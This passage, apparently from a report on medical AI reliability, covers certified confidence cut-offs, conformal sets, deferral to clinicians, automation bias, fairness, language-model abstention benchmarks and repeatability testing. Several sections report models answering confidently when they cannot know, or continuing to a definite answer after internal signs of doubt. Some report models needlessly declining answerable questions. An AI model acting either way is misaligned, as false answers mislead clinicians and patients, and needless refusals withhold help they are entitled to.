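Fixed-sequence testing wastes less data. The hospital sets the order of the cut-offs before it looks at the results, starting with the strictest. It tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. In the example, the cut-offs at 97%, 90% and 80% pass and the one at 70% fails, so the hospital can use the 80% cut-off. The procedure can certify a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

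A system can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still miss too many urgent patients. If 50 of the 500 answered films were urgent and nine of the 15 errors were missed urgent films, the miss rate would be 18%, above the hospital's limit of 15%. Learn-then-Test can control the overall error rate and the miss rate at once by using the larger of their two p-values.

The certificate applies only while new films come from the same source as the calibration films. If the hospital installs a new scanner after certifying a cut-off, it has to test the cut-off again.

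### Sets of answers

A system that chooses between many diseases does not have to give either one answer or none. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. For a rate of 95% and 500 calibration films, it works as follows:

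1. Give each calibration film a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the 476th smallest, because 501 × 0.95 is 475.95. Call this score q.
3. For a new film, include every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. The X-ray tool would give one answer for a film with a 90% probability of being urgent. For a film with a 60% probability, it would give both answers, which amounts to withholding. A tool that names diseases could return "pneumonia or heart failure", which is more useful to a doctor than no answer.

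The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration films and the new film were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new film's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 476 is 476/501, just over 95%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

The 95% is an average over all films, including those given both answers, which cannot be wrong. With q at 0.7, the tool would give both answers for 100 of the 700 films in the earlier table and a single answer for the other 600, of which 33 would be wrong. The error rate would be 4.7% over all 700 films but 5.5% among the 600 with a single answer. A hospital that wants to limit errors among films given a single answer therefore needs a method such as Learn-then-Test.

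The errors can also be concentrated in one group. If 10% of films are urgent, the tool could miss half of them and still meet the 95% guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating separately for each class or patient group, which guarantees the rate within each.

When the films change, exchangeability fails, but the developer can recover some of the guarantee. For a covariate shift, the developer can weight each calibration case by how much more or less common such cases have become. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used on 5% infants and 95% adults. Infants would get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and adults 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. This restores the full guarantee if the weights are right and the relationship between images and diseases has not changed. Both conditions are hard to check when a new scanner arrives.

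For gradual drift, the developer can give recent cases more weight, for example by cutting each film's weight by 1% every time a new film is added. The guaranteed rate then falls by at most twice the weighted average distance between the old cases and the new one, where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, from 0 to 1. If that average were 0.01, the guarantee would fall from 95% to 93%. In practice, nobody knows the distances exactly. The weighting also limits precision to that of about 200 equally weighted films, however many the hospital has collected.

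Adaptive versions correct themselves as the right answers arrive. After each film, the software updates the error rate a at which it builds the next set:

new a = old a + γ × (0.05 − error)

The error is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.0095, which makes the sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Because a cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the miss rate must average out near 5%. After 10,000 films, the average is within about one percentage point of 5%, whatever shift occurs. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the tool could make many errors on Monday and compensate by giving both answers for most films on Tuesday.

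### Modelling the person as well as the software

None of these methods considers who receives a withheld case. If a model is 70% sure of a film and radiologists are right on 95% of similar ones, passing it on makes sense. If radiologists are also right only 70% of the time, deferral uses their time for no gain. Learning to defer means estimating both and passing on a case when:

P(person is right) − cost of the person's time > P(model is right)

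Researchers often train the model and the deferral rule together, but a hospital usually cannot alter a commercial product. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022, published in Nature Medicine in 2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, a system that works with a finished model. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how the scores are distributed in four groups of cases, divided by whether disease was present and whether clinicians said it was. It then calculates the scores at which clinicians have been more reliable than the model, and defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. The developer chooses how to weight sensitivity against specificity.

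The main test used past breast scans from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Two readers normally examine each scan there, and a third sometimes settles disagreements.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting for specificity cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It also cut false alarms from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer, a drop of about a fifth, although the study's summary gives 25%. The setting for sensitivity raised false alarms to 49 per 1,000. Dvijotham and colleagues still counted its specificity as no worse than that of double reading, because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. That margin is too generous for screening because it would allow false alarms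 to more than double.

The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial tools that detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using data from 23,954 people screened in Dhaka. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the tools, with radiologists reading between a quarter and a third of the films. The other two tools were already much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC barely improved on them even when it was trained directly on the test cases. A hospital can run the same check on its past cases before it pays for any human reading.

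All these results are simulations. The clinicians had read the cases in the ordinary way, without a message that software had declined to answer.

### What people do with a withheld case

People often accept a system's output even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Withholding wrong answers should prevent this if people then decide as they would without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

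The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause alone or together, and decided which of three treatments to give each patient. They all assessed three cases without AI, then six more with a model's predictions. On those six, 125 randomly assigned clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The results below cover only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the prediction for withholding.

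| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the excess of unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left out more needed treatments than they did without AI, a statistically significant increase. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance. A real system could not identify its own errors this well, so it would also show clinicians some wrong predictions.

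Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still shown may have drawn attention away from the missing ones. The order of the cases might also have contributed, since those without AI always came first. For the X-ray tool, labelling a film "not assessed" is still safer than leaving it unmarked, but staff may treat the label as mildly reassuring.

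Experience with decision-support tools may help. The share of needed treatments not given rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more doctors and more older people, so experience may not explain the difference. The result is consistent with CSET's advice to train operators, and such training could include cases on which the system gives no answer.

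Bondi and colleagues found a more favourable effect in a simpler task. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right on half. The researchers varied whether they told people that the model had deferred and whether they showed them its prediction.

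People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither the model's prediction nor a notice that it had deferred, and 61.9% of the time when they saw only the notice. The researchers think the notice may have made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When people saw a wrong prediction without the notice, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

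Both experiments support hiding the prediction when the system defers, but they differ on whether the deferral notice itself is harmless. Participants in the photograph experiment gave a single yes-or-no answer for each image, while the clinicians had to judge several diseases with some predictions visible and others missing. A hospital whose tool reports several findings should therefore give more weight to the clinical study, and test the wording of its deferral message on its own staff.

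### Harder cases for the people who remain

A common objection to abstention is that it gives the hardest cases to people who may already be tired. The evidence supports the claim about difficulty. In the full set of Serengeti photographs, the model was right on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Volunteers had been right on about 96% of all photographs, but study participants were right on only roughly 60% of the selected deferred ones. On photographs that the model got wrong, people did no better than guessing, and they did worse when its prediction misled them.

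A forecast based on people's average accuracy can therefore overstate the benefit of deferral. Suppose a hospital replaced a reader with software that had the same error rates as the X-ray tool. If the software had to answer on the 286 films where it would otherwise withhold an answer, it would make about 79 errors. If radiologists got 5% of those films wrong, deferral would prevent about 64 errors a day. If they got 20% wrong because the films were difficult, it would prevent about 21. With the actual X-ray tool, radiologists read every film anyway, so withholding an answer changes the order of their work but does not add to it.

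Neither experiment measured tiredness. The clinical survey took about 20 minutes and the animal task 20 to 30, so neither can show how people judge such cases at the end of a night shift. Deferral can also reduce the total workload. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would need at most three hours a month for the deferred photographs, compared with about 300 hours for all the photographs. People could then have more time for each case, though few of the cases would be easy. The objection is a good reason to measure accuracy on deferred cases during real shifts, but it does not show that keeping the model's answers would be better.

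The hospital also needs a plan for days when the tool withholds far more answers than usual, for example after a scanner fault. Suspending the tool and reading films in order of arrival would be safer than lowering the cut-off to clear the backlog, because lowering it would release the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Uneven effects on patients

Abstention can also make a system less fair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five image and text datasets on which models were known to rely on shortcuts. As the models withheld more answers, average accuracy rose on all five. The group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and on one dataset of photographs its accuracy fell.

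One of the collections contained 156,848 chest X-rays, and the model's task was to detect fluid around the lung. The shortcut was a chest tube or other support device, much like the drains in the NIH films of collapsed lungs. As the model answered a smaller share of cases, its accuracy on the worst group of X-rays sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

Abstention can lower a group's accuracy because it removes uncertain answers and keeps confident errors. Suppose the X-ray tool relied on chest drains and met 100 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain:

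| Tool's confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 40 |
| Low | 20 | 10 |

Suppose an AI system reads 100 radiology films and is uncertain about 30 of them. If it answered every film, it would be right on 50%. If it withheld the 30 uncertain answers, it would be right on 30 of the other 70, or 43%. Radiologists would look at the 30 withheld films sooner, but the 40 patients whose films the system had confidently misread would be no better off.

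Jones and colleagues found that the problem was much smaller when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. Training models this way requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, and they may not have recorded the feature that defines the groups.

A system can abstain more often for one group than for another without being unfair. CoDoC deferred more scans from women over 70, for whom the model was less reliable than the readers, even though it was not given their ages. How often each group receives wrong answers and what happens to its withheld cases matter more. The hospital should therefore calculate coverage and selective risk separately for each group.

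Certifying a separate cut-off for each group takes more data. By the 3/n rule, the tool must answer about 60 films from a group, all correctly, before the hospital can show that the error rate for that group is below 5%. If 3% of the answers are wrong, the hospital needs several hundred answers. Hospitals may have to pool their films for small groups, which is valid only if the tool works equally well at each hospital.

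## Language models as decision support

Input checks, drift alarms and confidence cut-offs all require someone to be able to describe a normal case. That is much harder for a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and then trained to follow instructions. Suppose the hospital uses one to read the short note a doctor writes when requesting a chest X-ray. The model assigns each request to one of a few reasons, such as injury or infection, so that the X-ray goes to the right radiologist.

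The conditions for the X-ray tool specify parameters such as age and projection, which software can read from the image file, but a doctor's note has no such parameters. A doctor asking about a collapsed lung might write "Fell off ladder, short of breath" or "?PTX post fall", or could word the same request in countless other ways. The model would also accept a nurse's question about a drug dose, or a note pasted from the wrong patient's record, because these are text too.

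The hospital usually can't compare the notes with the training data either to see whether a note is out-of-distribution, because suppliers of the leading models mostly keep that data secret. Even a published set of exam questions may not be a fair test, because the model may have been trained on the answers.

A language model's answer gives little warning when the question lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The dose can't be calculated without it, but a model can still assume a weight and reply fluently with a precise number.

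### Limiting the questions and the answers

A hospital can recover some of the protection of written design conditions by restricting what reaches the model and what the model may return.

The simplest restriction is a fixed list of tasks and options. The request sorter has one task, and its options could be "injury", "infection", "check of a tube or line" and "none of these". Staff can then count its answers and measure its errors as they do for the X-ray tool. The list of options should be short. In *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a small model matched bank customers' messages to their purpose correctly 81% of the time when it had five purposes to choose from and 19% of the time when it had 77.

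A topic gate is a separate rule or classifier that checks whether a text is an X-ray request before the model processes it. It should catch the nurse's question about a dose, but probably not the note from the wrong record, which looks like an ordinary request. It will also stop some genuine requests, so the hospital has to test it like any other detector.

For tasks that need facts, the hospital can require the model to answer only from documents that the software supplies, such as the current guideline, and to cite the passage it used. If no passage supports an answer, the model must decline. This is meant to prevent hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a method built around an instruction to abstain without evidence, using 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. The models answered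 correctly or rightly declined on 96% to 98% of the questions, but two of them declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

Citing a source makes an answer easier to check, but the source can be wrong. The US targeting database contained a false entry before the Minab strike, and a model that cited that entry accurately would still have given a wrong answer.

Without a "none of these" option, the sorter would have to put any request that fits none of its categories into a wrong one. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from some questions, even a system built to withhold doubtful answers withheld only about 40% of its answers to those questions. In another of their tests, half the requests matched no listed purpose, but "none of the above" was available. The larger of their two main models chose correctly 87% of the time in that test.

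If a decision-support system can answer "none of these", that option needs its own test, because models can be bad at choosing it. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who changed medical exam questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The accuracy of leading systems fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

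When the model declines to answer, the software should show a fixed message instead of the model's own words. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist. It examined 64 responses in which a model had declined. Of these, 23 went on to make specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information.

### Questions without an answer

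A model that answers open questions has no list of options to fall back on, so it has to decline to answer when no definite answer is possible. AbstentionBench tests whether models do this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions into six kinds, shown here with invented hospital examples.

| Kind | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
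|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows | Which of today's patients will have lung cancer in 2040? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Which rib is broken? (None is.) |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Which antibiotic does this month's guideline put first? |
| Subjective | It depends on personal values | Is another month of treatment worth the side effects? |
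| Underspecified context | The case lacks a necessary fact | What dose does this child need? (No weight given.) |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | Is the left one better? |

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model can abstain by responding that it does not know, requesting a missing detail or pointing out a false assumption. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

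The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but did poorly on the other kinds. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, recall was close to zero. Size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) abstained about equally well.

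Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training improved accuracy on answerable questions but made the models 24% worse on average at abstaining, or declining to answer, when questions were unanswerable. Abstention was worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets. Some responses expressed doubt in the intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer. When the researchers let s1.1 write more steps, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

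They also tested a model called Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. For most kinds of question, abstention improved while the model learned from example answers and from comparisons between answers, then fell when the developers began to reward verifiably correct answers. This suggests that the reward contributes to poor abstention.

The comparison covers only two pairs of models, and giving o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects. In later tests, reasoning did not always reduce abstention. *HalluHard* (2026) found that GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer significantly more often than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Changing the reward may also help, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a benefit from rewarding efficient reasoning.

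A simpler remedy is an instruction that lists the situations in which the model should not answer. In the AbstentionBench tests, this made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without much increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem.

### Signals inside the model

A model can answer a question confidently even when its internal values indicate that the question has no answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with a missing condition or another flaw. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise they invented the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

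The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, using values from inside each network on 2,000 pairs of such problems. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy was mostly above 80%. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and demanded an immediate answer, the models also correctly answered "I don't know" to many problems they otherwise failed to decline.

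The evidence supports the claim that the network's internal values contain information about whether a problem is solvable. This is narrower than the paper's title, which implies that the models knowingly make errors. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which helped linear classifiers find unfamiliar inputs in Balachandran's tests. It may do worse on kinds of flaw that its examples did not include.

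Even so, developers can use the signal. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that detects it while the model reasons and steers the model towards declining to answer when a problem looks unsolvable. In the model that already abstained most often, the monitor raised the abstention rate on unsolvable problems from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. A hospital could use this method only with a model whose internal values it can read, and most commercial services do not give access to those values.

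### Training a model to give up safely

If a right answer earns 1 in training and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a safe fallback, such as declining, a reward c between 0 and 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so attempting is worthwhile when p ≥ c. This is Chow's rule again, with 1 − c as the penalty for withholding an answer.

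Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to learn this rule. With some values of c, the model soon learned to give up on everything, which left it no successes to learn from. The researchers' method, GracefulRL, therefore maximises a different quantity:

J = (1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so J becomes very low if the model never succeeds or always makes errors. Suppose c is 0.8 and the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a certain problem. Under the simple reward, the best policy is never to attempt the problem. But J is highest when the model attempts it a quarter of the time, which causes some errors but still produces some successes.

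Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, each with an added phrase specifying how cautious the model should be. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the share of problems answered wrongly from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower than under the setting that required the model always to attempt an answer.

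The 8.9% is a share of all problems, including those the model declined. At the least cautious setting, the model got 79.1% wrong, so it solved at most 20.9% there and therefore at most 17.8% at the most cautious setting. This means at least a third of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were wrong. That is much safer than before, but a user still couldn't accept an answer just because the model gave one rather than declining.

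The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at a low setting to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding safe play cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised successes from 67.4% to 77.4%.

The researchers did not test coding agents, long tasks or language models with more than 4 billion parameters. They also point out that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify. It is easy for the request sorter, because a person can read any request the model labels "not sorted".

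### Knowledge and abstention in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 answer many more factual questions correctly than those of a year earlier, but they still tend to guess when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, measures this with difficult questions from several fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as 0.

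In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 57%, with an index of 20. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, with an index of 43, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44.

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
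| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |

The error rate among answered questions more than halved, mainly because the newer models got more answers right. All three models answered roughly nine questions in ten. When Claude Fable 5.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time and declined to answer the rest of the time.

Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) expresses this as a lower limit on wrong answers:

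share wrong ≥ share answered − highest possible share right

If a model's knowledge allows it to get at most 20% of a set of questions right and it answers 90% of them, at least 70% of the questions will get a wrong answer.

Declining more questions can reduce hallucination, but it can also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions. Llama declined more of the remaining questions and hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would make them of little use to someone who needed the answers.

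Unlike the questions in AbstentionBench, these factual questions have answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested none of the late-2026 models. A model could improve on one kind of question without improving on the other, so a hospital should test the exact model it plans to use on both kinds.

### Certified cut-offs when the requests change

A fixed list of options lets a hospital apply the methods it uses for ordinary classifiers. Saeed and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 preprint that studied four kinds of shift. Their system, SHIFT-JEV, numbers the options, begins the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and reads the probability the model assigns to each number.

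| Shift | In the tests | For the request sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Bank messages, financial posts and exam questions | A new specialty uses its own vocabulary |
| Class prior (label shift) | Some news topics become much more common than others | Infections increase in winter |
| Emerging classes | Half the requests match no listed purpose | Doctors request films for a new reason |
| Candidate set | Options in a new order or wording, a near-duplicate option, or no right option | The hospital renames its categories |

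Domain shift hurt performance the most. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was right on 73% of familiar questions but 18% of the bank messages. The larger one, Qwen3-4B, fell from 91% to 55%, and both models remained far too confident.

The researchers first trained the models further on familiar tasks. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the options' scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two options whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 88% if T is 1 and 73% if T is 2. The two steps cut the smaller model's average gap between confidence and accuracy under shift from 0.289 to 0.087.

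SHIFT-JEV then calculates a risk score, an estimate of how likely the decision is to be wrong. Logistic regression combines three groups of signals:

- **Uncertainty:** the highest probability, its lead over the second, how evenly the probabilities are spread, and the number of options.
- **Format:** how much probability the model gives to the option numbers instead of other text.
- **Consistency:** whether the decision stays the same when the options change places. The researchers used this only with the smaller model because it doubles the cost.

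The software answers only if the risk score is below a cut-off. The researchers certified the cut-offs with Learn-then-Test at 90% confidence, using questions not used to fit the score. They checked each cut-off in nine shifted settings with three training runs, for 27 tests per model. A cut-off failed if more than 10% of the answers it let through were wrong.

| Method | Answered (smaller / larger model) | Average error rate | Failures out of 27 |
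|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified cut-off | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
| Uncertainty signals only, certified cut-off | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33% / 60% | 5.2% / 6.2% | 4 / 6 |

The uncertainty signals alone did about as well as the full system. They probably beat the highest probability because they account for the number of options, since a 50% probability means something different with two options than with 77. Conformal sets did badly partly because they do not limit the error rate among single answers.

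The averages do not show that the system was hardly any use in some settings. On the bank messages and financial posts, it withheld almost every answer, so a person would have to handle those cases. Withholding was the safe choice, because even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions there were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

When the target was 5% instead of 10%, the full system withheld every answer in five of six runs, even on familiar questions. It had only 400 questions for certification, which was too few to certify the 5% target unless the answers were almost free of errors. The system had no failures at that target, but only because it answered almost nothing under shift.

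To detect a class-prior shift, SHIFT-JEV also counts each class among the model's last 50 decisions and compares the counts with the normal shares in a chi-squared test, as the hospital does with the X-ray tool's daily flags. The test detected 95% of strong class-prior shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 decisions. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target. Alarms based on confidence or on the text's internal features detected at most 1% of the shifts.

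After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter cut-off. This usually helped, but not enough when the model was confidently wrong. On general exam questions, the larger model still exceeded the 10% limit in 84% of simulated streams, down from 100%.

The guarantee behind the cut-offs covers only inputs like those in the calibration data, so the failure counts apply only to the shifts tested. The 27 tests are not independent because they reuse the same questions across runs. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have. No independent reviewers had checked the paper. A hospital could copy the design, but it would need to recertify the cut-offs with its own model and requests. It would also need a supplier that discloses the probability of each option.

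### Right in general, wrong for the patient

An answer can be correct in a textbook and still be wrong for the patient in front of the doctor. Li, Reis and colleagues, in *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, which Nature Medicine published in February 2026, call this a contextual error. The output looks plausible but misses a critical fact about the patient or the situation. Some invented examples:

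| Context | Usually sound advice | Why it is wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| Specialty | Repeat the scan of a tiny lung nodule in a year | The patient is in a cancer clinic, and the nodule may be a spread of a known tumour |
| Place | Order a CT scan today | The nearest scanner is a day's journey away |
| Patient | Give the standard dose of an antibiotic | The patient's kidneys are failing |

The preprint of *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025) gives two common causes. One is distribution shift between hospitals, regions or populations. The other is that many models learn mainly from general medical literature, exam-style questions or narrow tasks that leave out the complexity of real care.

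The restrictions on a general model may not catch these errors. The question about the antibiotic is on a permitted topic, and the model can cite a real guideline for its answer. The question also looks complete, so the model has no obvious reason to abstain.

Li, Reis and colleagues explain why the usual remedies only partly help. A user can describe the context in the prompt, but results depend on who writes the prompt, and emergency staff have little time to revise it. Software can retrieve relevant documents, but good ones may not exist for patients from under-represented groups or poorer regions. Developers can train the model further on local cases, but this requires carefully chosen data and can make the model worse at other tasks.

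One article proposes "context switching", in which a model adjusts to the specialty, place, patient and available data during use, without further training. This will probably require new kinds of data, model design and testing, according to the article. The article sets out a direction for research and does not report a trial of such a system.

Until such systems exist, the hospital can collect the context itself. A form could require the patient's age, weight and kidney function, as well as details of the clinic's equipment, before the software sends a question to the model. Relying on the model to ask for this information would be riskier. Stanford Medicine cites work by Johri and colleagues in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions and deal with incomplete information.

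The hospital can also test the model on pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact. A tester might submit the antibiotic question once for a patient with healthy kidneys and once for a patient with kidney failure. If the drug needs a lower dose in kidney failure and the model recommends the same dose both times, it has made a contextual error, even though one of the two answers was right.

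## Measuring whether the same case gets the same answer

The two antibiotic questions should get different answers because the patients' kidneys differ, but cases with no relevant differences should get the same answer. To measure how often they do, a hospital can borrow methods that laboratories have long used to compare measurements.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, defines repeatability as the agreement between results when the same operator measures the same item with the same equipment within a short time. It defines reproducibility as the agreement between results when different laboratories measure identical items by the same method, with their own operators and equipment. For an AI system, a change of scanner, site or wording corresponds to a change of laboratory.

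The standard combines the two sources of variation by adding variances:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the total standard deviation. Suppose the X-ray tool also gave each film an urgency score from 0 to 100. If the scores for repeated films of a patient on one scanner had a standard deviation of 3 points, and the standard deviation between scanners was 4 points, s_R would be √(9 + 16) = 5 points.

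Two results will differ by less than about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 × √2, because both results vary) 95% of the time. Two scores from the same scanner would therefore usually be within 8 points of each other, and two scores from different scanners within 14. Repeating the test on one scanner, however often, would never show the 14-point limit.

### Designing the study

If the hospital submits the same image file twice, the X-ray tool will probably return the same answer, because nothing in its calculation is random. This is worth confirming, but the test does not show whether the tool would give the same answer for a second film of the same patient. The hospital should not expose patients to extra radiation to find out, but it can compare the tool's answers on pairs of films that doctors ordered anyway, provided nobody treated the patient in between. It can also process one exposure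 with two image settings that radiologists consider equivalent.

The measured rate of disagreement depends on which cases are tested. A film that the tool scores at 99% will rarely get a different answer when it is run again, while one near the threshold often may. A random sample of ordinary films gives the rate that the hospital will see in practice. A set of borderline films helps to find the causes of disagreement, but its rate will be much higher, so the hospital should report the two results separately.

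Staff should change one thing at a time and record everything they hold constant, including the model version. For the language model that sorts X-ray requests, they might resubmit each request unchanged, then at a busier time of day, then in different words, then with the answer options in a different order. If they changed several things at once, they could not tell why the answers varied.

How many times to repeat each request depends on what the hospital wants to know. With a budget of 1,000 runs, 500 requests run twice usually give a better estimate of the overall disagreement rate than 50 requests run 20 times, because 50 requests are a small sample of the hospital's work. Finding out which requests are unstable takes more repeats. If the answer to a request changes in one run out of ten, the hospital will see a change only 18% of the time with two runs, 41% with five and 88% with 20.

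If no answers change, the 3/n rule gives the highest rate of change that is still plausible.

### Which measure fits which output

For categories such as "urgent" and "not urgent", the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases that get the same answer twice. It can look high just because one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

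κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the hospital processes 1,000 exposures with two image settings and runs two tools on them. The usual tool marks urgent films, and the other reports collapsed lungs. Each tool gives the same number of positive results under both settings.

| | Urgent | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Positive with both settings | 150 | 5 |
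| Positive with only one setting | 60 | 30 |
| Negative with both settings | 790 | 965 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 97% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 70% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The collapsed-lung tool has the higher percent agreement, but of the 20 films it flags with one setting, it flags only five with the other. This problem shows up in kappa. But kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so a hospital should not compare its kappa with that of a clinic where far fewer patients are ill. The counts are more useful than kappa. For ordered categories such as low, medium and high risk, weighted kappa penalizes a change from low to high more than a change to the next category.

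Numerical scores need other measures. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between repeats)

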